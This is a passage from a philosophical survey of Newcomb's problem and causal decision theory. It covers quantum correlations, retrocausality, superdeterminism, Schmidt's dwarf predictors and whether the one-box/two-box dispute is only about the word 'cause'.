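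Schwarz replies that Ahmed's assumptions about chance are the ones Bell refuted, and that nothing in CDT requires them. If the chance of a match is 25% according to quantum theory, a causal theorist should use that figure. Ahmed wants the chances to measure how far one event promotes another, but Schwarz doubts that any coherent kind of chance does this. Suppose both devices were on setting 3 and the run is over, but you haven't seen the result. Buying a bet on a match doesn't influence the displays, but it would be strange to infer from this that the chance of a match is only 50%, when the displays already agree.

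In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017) also deny that these are Newcomb problems. Once the settings are given, choosing one bet rather than another neither influences the readings nor provides evidence about them, so CDT and EDT should agree. They think Ahmed takes the word "causal" in the theory's name too seriously. They take CDT to be concerned with whether outcomes depend on acts in a lawlike way, and quantum theory describes lawlike dependencies that may not be causal.

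The predictor's forecasts are also reliably correlated with people's choices, so this might seem to let in too much. But Koberinski and colleagues still recommend taking both boxes in a small Newcomb problem with $50 in the open box, up to $1,000 in the closed one, and a personality tester who is right 60% of the time. They suggest the difference is that common causes do not screen off the quantum correlations. This distinction is principled and does not involve time or signals.

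Ahmed anticipated part of the criticism by suggesting that the chances might vary from one run to the next, and so need not match the long-run frequencies. Koberinski and colleagues answer that if the chances in every run obey Bell's limit, so does their average. They add the condition that the settings are independent of whatever varies between runs, but this condition fails under superdeterminism. They also object that another theorem rules out Ahmed and Caulton's superdeterministic model, but this doesn't rule out every superdeterministic theory. So the replies seem to succeed for acausal correlation, but Cavalcanti's ticket remains a problem for anyone who takes superdeterminism seriously.

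### Influence on the particles' past

On the retrocausal reading, the particles' state when they leave their source depends partly on the measurements the players will later choose. An influence could run back from Alice's measurement to the source and then forward to Charlie's particle without travelling faster than light. The particles can then carry different instructions when both inputs will be 1 than when both will be 0. The proof of the 75% limit no longer applies, because it assumes that the instructions are the same for all four combinations of inputs.

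According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retrocausality in Quantum Mechanics*, the most developed theory of this kind is the transactional interpretation, which builds on work by the physicists John Wheeler and Richard Feynman. Price has also defended the retrocausal approach. Norsen and Price's *Lapsing Quickly into Fatalism* (2021), a dialogue about Bell's views on the approach, was loosely inspired by a letter Bell sent Price in 1988.

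Allowing backward causation doesn't by itself explain the experiments. If the instructions could depend on the inputs in any way, the players could win every round, so a retrocausal theory also has to explain why they win only 85.4% of the time.

If the retrocausal reading is true, CDT has no difficulty with the game. The causal graph has arrows from the players' measurements to the particles' earlier states, and from those states to the answers, so CDT uses the probabilities given by quantum theory. CDT therefore agrees with EDT that Alice should pay up to 85.4 cents for the ticket.

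Superdeterminism can involve the same correlation between measurements and earlier states as retrocausality. It differs only in attributing the correlation to a common cause, in which case CDT values the ticket at no more than 75 cents. Someone who thinks that causes by definition precede their effects can't accept the retrocausal description and has to call the correlation something other than causation. Unless she follows Koberinski and colleagues in counting other dependencies, she will turn down an 80-cent ticket that pays 85.4 cents on average. Her definition then makes her forgo an average profit of 5.4 cents in a game that people can set up in a laboratory.

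There is some reason to prefer the retrocausal description to the superdeterministic one. Experimenters can choose their measurements on a whim or let radiation from distant parts of the universe determine them. Superdeterminism requires the particles to share a suitable common cause with every such method. On Price's agency theory, a correlation that survives random choice in this way looks like causation. As another option, Fourny (2019), in *Contingent free choice*, drops an assumption that he says physicists and causal decision theorists usually share, namely that a choice is independent of everything a signal from it couldn't reach. But he says that the past depends on the choice counterfactually, not causally.

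Bilking doesn't threaten the retrocausal reading as long as nobody can learn the particles' hidden state before choosing a measurement. Cavalcanti argues that the state must stay hidden in any case, since someone who knew it could send signals faster than light. Nonlocal theories need a similar restriction. Koberinski and colleagues explain that in Bohmian mechanics, measuring one particle influences the other, but people can't know the particles' exact state, and averaging over the possible states hides the influence.

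The same restriction limits how much quantum retrocausality could support one-boxing. If it exists, causes in our world don't always come before their effects. But a forecast that somebody has acted on is a large-scale event with ordinary records, unlike the hidden state of a particle. A person could be confident that measurements influence the particles' past while thinking it extremely unlikely that her choice of boxes influenced a forecast.

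### Schmidt's dwarfs

Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, tries to describe a physically possible Newcomb problem without quantum physics. In his story, the laws of physics are classical and deterministic, and the predictors are dwarfs made of particles far smaller than ours. They measure the player's body and surroundings so precisely that they can calculate up to 24 hours ahead what he will do.

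The player finds a cheque for £1,000 on his kitchen table and has one minute to take it or leave it. Exactly 24 hours before the minute ends, the dwarfs put a second cheque, too small for any human instrument to detect, in a box. This cheque is for £1,000,000 if they forecast that he would leave the £1,000, and for £0 otherwise. A bank will exchange it for an ordinary cheque.

The dwarfs can affect human-sized objects by nudging their particles, but the effect takes at least 24 hours and one minute to become noticeable. So even if his choice influences what they did 24 hours earlier, he can't notice the effects of what they did until at least a minute after he has chosen. He can't find out the forecast in time to defy it, and no causal loop can form.

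Schmidt concedes that an earlier arrangement of particles causes both the forecast and the choice, and that no matter or energy travels into the past. But he points out that under deterministic laws, the whole earlier state of the universe is a common cause of any two later events. If having a common cause were enough to show that one event didn't cause another, nothing would cause anything. He thinks people in this world would come to say that the player influences the forecast, because leaving the £1,000 is a means of getting the million. They would also hold the player responsible for what follows from the forecast. If robots killed a dwarf whenever they forecast that the player would take the £1,000, and he took it knowing this, Schmidt expects that a court would convict him of murder.

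Two-boxers won't accept the first of these reasons, because they deny that leaving the £1,000 is a means of getting the million. Even the dwarfs' advice doesn't clearly favour Schmidt. They advise anyone who asks before the forecast to leave the £1,000, and they consider advice pointless afterwards. A causal theorist could agree with both statements.

In *Backward Causation, Isolation and the Pursuit of Justice*, Ćirković and Cvetićanin doubt that the dwarfs could make their forecast. Astronomers can predict the planets because the solar system is so isolated, but a person constantly interacts with his bed, his dinner and other people. If forces act instantly at any distance, as in Newton's theory of gravity, the dwarfs would need data about the entire universe. If nothing travels faster than light, they would need data only from within 24 light-hours, but data from the edge of that region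 would take 24 hours to arrive.

This is a good objection to an infallible forecast made a day in advance. It is a weaker objection to the game, because a Newcomb problem doesn't need an infallible predictor, and most of what happens light-hours away probably makes no difference to whether someone takes a cheque. Schmidt also admits that he has not proved from any particular laws that such dwarfs could exist.

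Ćirković and Cvetićanin object to the murder trial too. In their version, a dwarf engineer forecasts the jury's verdict and gives the judge the forecast in a sealed envelope. If the jurors convict and the forecast turns out to be right, they have shown that their own decision followed from the positions of particles, just as the defence said the player's did. Ćirković and Cvetićanin conclude that the only consistent verdict seems to be an acquittal. But if the positions of particles excuse the player for taking the money, they also excuse the jurors for convicting him.

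## Whether the dispute is only about a word

Two people can agree about everything that happens in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about whether the agent's choice causes the forecast. To find out whether this disagreement matters, we can ask them to stop using the word "cause" and say instead which facts the agent should hold fixed when she considers an act, and which she should let vary with it. If their answers match in every case, they disagree only about the word.

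The main decision rules all fit one formula, which makes the test more exact. The value of an act A is

Σ P_A(w) × V(w), summed over every way w that things might turn out

P_A(w) is the probability the agent gives to w when she supposes that she does A, and V(w) is how good w is for her. Two people who use the same P_A for every act must recommend the same choice, even if only one of them says that the act causes an earlier event.

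### Four choices without the word "cause"

The table applies the test to the two boxes, the chewing-gum case, the twins in separate rooms, and the pauper who hears from the future that she will survive a battle. It assumes the gum chewer can't detect the gene by examining her desires.

| What varies with the act | Two boxes | Gum | Twins | Pauper's armour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only later events that the act can reach (CDT on its usual reading) | Take both | Chew | Don't cooperate | Buy if she expects to |
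| The same, plus the forecast and the contents of the box (CDT with an added arrow) | Take one | Chew | Don't cooperate | Buy if she expects to |
| Whatever the act is evidence about, given what she knows (EDT) | Take one | Don't chew | Cooperate | Don't buy |
| The output of her decision function, and whatever runs or models it (FDT) | Take one | Chew | Cooperate | No verdict, because the graph has a loop |

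The last row is less definite than the others because FDT has no complete rule for supposing that its output is different. But no two rows match in all four columns, so these are different rules, although a single case may not distinguish them.

In the pauper's case, the first two rows give the same result whether or not one believes in backward causation. One person may say that her survival causes the earlier report. Another may refuse to say this, and hold the words of the report fixed while allowing that they might have been false if she had acted differently. Both let her survival depend on whether she buys the armour, and since she cares only about surviving and keeping her savings, they give her the same advice. Someone who holds her survival itself fixed tells her not to buy.

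The gum column depends on why the gene and the habit are correlated. In the comments on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT*, a post on the web forum LessWrong about a gene linked to smoking, one reader imagined an evil predictor that examines an embryo and inserts a harmful gene if it forecasts that the person will smoke. Smokers would still carry the gene more often than other people. But anyone who lets the forecast vary with the act must now let the gene vary too, and so should not smoke. Someone who holds the past fixed will smoke in both the original case and this one.

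### Where only the words differ

Suppose an evidential theorist denies that her choice causes the forecast, and a causal theorist says it does. Both assign the same values to the two options, so here they disagree only about what to call the connection. They still disagree about the chewing gum case, because the evidential theorist lets the probability of the gene vary with the act and the causal theorist holds it fixed.

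Much of the forum debate about whether taking one box implies backward causation is verbal in the same way. *Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* assumes determinism, so only one course of events is real, and we construct the others to compare choices. If we change the agent's choice but not her past, we must imagine someone who was always going to take both boxes suddenly taking one, which violates the laws of physics. The author finds it more natural to imagine a different past as well, in which the predictor forecast one box. We reason backwards from the choice to the forecast only while constructing this world, and within it earlier events cause later ones as usual.

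The same author has also argued that backward causation isn't necessarily absurd. The two positions are compatible because backward causation might be possible without being needed to justify taking one box. On either position, the agent lets the forecast vary with the choice and takes one box. The author recognises this, writing that if a different past were enough for backward causation, we could concede that it exists and say, "So what?"

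The argument from consistency is weaker if the laws allow chance. A person with exactly the same past could then take one box or two without breaking any law, so consistency wouldn't require us to imagine a different forecast. Two-boxers can also accept that an imagined world with a different past needn't contain backward causation, but they want to know why an agent should compare worlds in which the box has different contents.

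Two commenters on the smoking post discussed a predictor who recorded the state of every atom a million years ago and calculated the agent's choice from it. One argued that the choice causes the forecast, because a different choice would have required different atoms and therefore a different forecast. The other drew separate arrows from the atoms to the forecast and to the choice. The second eventually agreed with the substance of the first's view and concluded that they were arguing about the definition of "cause".

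### Where the recommended acts differ

The main dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers remains even if we stop using the word "causation". In Fourny's account, a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty says it would have been empty even if she had taken it alone, so she imagines the predictor making a mistake. A one-boxer who finds the million says the box would have been empty if she had taken both, so she imagines the predictor being right again. They disagree about whether to hold the box's contents or the prediction's success fixed when imagining the other choice.

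The two sides can agree on every observable fact. Both can be 99% confident that a person who takes one box will find the million. They disagree about whether to use that figure when choosing, and more observations of the game would not settle this.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the difference in his 2021 essay "Can you control the past?" A computer program and its exact copy, far apart, receive identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. If the program holds the copy's choice fixed, taking is worth $1,000 more, as with the two boxes. If it lets the copy's choice vary with its own, sending is worth $1,000,000 and taking is worth $1,000. Carlsmith thinks taking the $1,000 would be "totally crazy", because the first comparison relies on outcomes in which the two programs choose differently, which can't happen barring a malfunction. Saying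 that neither program causes the other's choice doesn't answer this objection.

An agent who gives up the words "cause" and "rational" still has to decide how many boxes to take. Carlsmith nevertheless has some sympathy with the suspicion that the dispute has merely moved from the first word to the second. He says that taking both boxes is rational in one sense and taking one is rational in another, and he doubts that there is a deep question about which sense is the true one.

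Dummett hoped to set aside counterfactuals as well. He allowed that after taking one box he might be entitled to say that taking both would have paid more, but dismissed this as "only a remark about our use of counterfactual conditionals". Price and Liu reply that the ordinary use of "rational" may depend on such statements. For example, someone might hold that an act can't be rational if the agent knows in advance that she would have done better by acting differently. Dummett therefore can't treat claims about what "would" have happened as a matter of usage while assuming that his own judgement about what is rational is more than a matter of usage.

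### Arguments that change the meaning of "influence"

Some arguments about Newcomb's problem seem convincing because a word changes its meaning partway through. "Influence" has at least two meanings here:

- Physical: an agent influences an event if some process leads from her act to the event.
- Practical: an agent influences an event if she should let it vary when she compares her acts.

The dominance argument is hard to fault if the agent has no practical influence on what is in the box. If she should treat the contents as the same whichever act she considers, the act that pays more in each case is better. But two-boxers often defend the claim that she has no influence by pointing out that the predictor has left and that nothing she does can physically change the contents. These facts rule out only physical influence. Two-boxers also need the premise that an agent should treat an event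 as varying with her act only if a process leads from the act to the event.

The two-boxer's extra premise doesn't follow from the meaning of "influence", but that doesn't refute two-boxing. She can state the premise openly and support it with the advice of the friend behind the glass.

One-boxers can make a similar mistake. Dummett described taking one box as something that will very probably "result in" his getting the larger prize. Price and Liu note that causal theorists may object that this phrase is already causal. Two-boxers agree that people who take one box usually get the larger prize, but they deny that taking one box causes them to get it. If Dummett meant that it does, he was assuming what two-boxers deny.

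The word "fixed" causes the same trouble. *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation* describes a student who sees no point in studying for Friday's exam because the universe is deterministic and the result is already fixed. The student overlooks that the result is fixed partly because the decision whether to study is fixed too. Gallow assumes that facts about the future are just as fixed as facts about the past. If that is right, the fact that the money is already fixed isn't enough to support taking both boxes, because everything the choice will cause is equally fixed. The two-boxer has to show that the contents are fixed independently of the choice.

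### Reasons to keep "cause" narrow

In ordinary speech, causes come before their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people assume this so firmly that they have great difficulty imagining anything else. Someone who hears that a choice caused yesterday's forecast may therefore think this means people can send messages to the past. According to the encyclopedia, physicists in the 1960s and 1970s did consider whether tachyons, hypothetical particles that travel faster than light, could carry such messages.

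Experimenters also need a word for what changes when they intervene, and they would have to find a new one if "cause" covered every correlation that might matter to a decision. For example, commenters on the smoking post suggested random assignment or a tobacco tax as ways to find out whether smoking causes cancer or a gene causes both. Dates also let researchers rule out some explanations without a trial, such as the idea that smoking gave people the genes they were born with.

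But these reasons don't support excluding every earlier effect. Suppose the agent tosses a coin and takes one box if it lands heads and both if tails. If the predictor foresees the toss with 99% accuracy, a friend who looks into the opaque box the day before the toss can learn how the coin will probably land. The agent could also send the friend a message by choosing one box for "yes" and both for "no". A predictor who only studies character can't foresee the toss, so the friend can't learn anything about it from the box.

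When the predictor reads character, someone who wants to avoid suggesting that signals can be sent to the past has a reason not to say that the choice causes the forecast. That reason doesn't apply when the predictor foresees how the coin lands, because a signal to the past would then be possible. Restricting causation to future effects rules out the word "cause" in both cases.

### Reasons to widen it

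If "cause" covered everything that an agent should let vary, she could use one account of dependence for all her choices, without treating earlier events as a special case. Lewis's formula could stay as it is, since it contains no dates. One commenter on the smoking post wrote that, for a predictor who can calculate the whole history of the universe, ruling out arrows from later events to earlier ones would be as silly as ruling out arrows from east to west.

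Even if we defined "cause" to allow effects on the past, we would still need a rule for deciding which correlations count as causal. Stradis (2022), in *Backward Causation: Harder Than It Looks*, examines Albert's view that people can sometimes cause past events. Taken at face value, the view seems to make backward causation "rife", though Stradis argues that this consequence can be avoided. The gum case raises the same worry, because the wider definition doesn't tell us whether chewing causes the gene.

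Widening the meaning of "cause" would also confuse the existing vocabulary. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) defines "Newcomblike" problems as those in which an act provides evidence about the world beyond its causal effect. If taking one box counts as causing the million to be there, Newcomb's problem may no longer fit that definition.

The name "causal decision theory" would become ambiguous too. Some commenters on the smoking post insisted that a theory that recommends taking one box isn't CDT and should have its own name. Another replied that the mathematics of CDT doesn't mention time. Schwarz reports a similar objection from Ahmed in the debate about betting on the past: a theory that relies on non-causal dependence doesn't deserve to be called "causal". Even if Ahmed is right about the name, this gives Suzie no reason to change her bet.

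### Using a second word

One compromise is to keep "cause" narrow and use another word for the wider relation. Carlsmith uses "control". In his example of the copied program, if one copy writes a message on its whiteboard, the other copy, light-years away, writes the same message on its own. They couldn't make the messages differ even for a prize of $10 million. He concludes that each copy controls what the other writes without causing it.

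He also applies the word to the past, and distinguishes control from change much as Yudkowsky distinguishes "determine" from "change". He thinks a choice on Friday can settle what was true on Monday, even though nobody can change what a fridge contained at a given moment on Monday from milk to juice.

A reader of the essay objected that it would be more natural to say that the past controls the agent, or that the two are merely correlated. Carlsmith replied that he wasn't especially attached to the word "control" and mainly cared about whether to reject CDT. The objection has some force, because "control" usually suggests that one party is in charge, and the two copies are in the same position. *notes on can you control the past*, a reply to the essay, attributes the apparent magic to a faulty framing in which "you" refers to only one physical copy. If "you" refers to the computation that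 both copies run, writing on both boards is no stranger than doing the same thing in two places. But this explanation doesn't cover a predictor who merely knows someone well and doesn't run the same computation.

Carlsmith's account of when we feel in control suggests a test that involves repeating a choice many times. If you play Newcomb's game repeatedly with toy money, choosing by whim, by elaborate reasoning or by counting the letters in a sentence, and the predictor is right every time, it starts to feel as if you can decide what is in the box. The same test can be applied to the gene linked to smoking. If half the population carries the gene, and you are born a million times and never smoke, you carry it either about half the time, in which case the correlation has failed, or almost never. In the second case, he thinks it is no longer obvious that avoiding smoking is a mistake.

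The test is less helpful if the predictor is reliable only when people choose seriously, for real money. Choosing by whim would then break the correlation, and the feeling of control would fade. Carlsmith would still take one box, because he bases his choice on whether the correlation holds in the actual game. So the word "control" doesn't settle the question on which Price's random test and Price and Liu's comparison of how people fare differ.

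The word "control" also seems to apply too widely. Carlsmith imagines someone reading about prison camps in the First World War who hopes that the guards were kind. Because human beings think alike, her kindness today is slight evidence of theirs. Should she be kinder for that reason? One might answer that the correlation is too weak to matter. Others will think it makes no sense to try to improve the past, however strong the correlation. They accept the fixed-past rule, and calling the relation "control" gives them no reason to abandon it.

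Separate terms for physical and logical dependence are more informative because they describe why two events are correlated. A forecast may depend logically on the agent's choice, through a shared computation, without depending on it physically. A two-boxer can accept this description and still say that only physical dependence should affect what she does. Dummett's term "quasi-causal" leads to the same disagreement.
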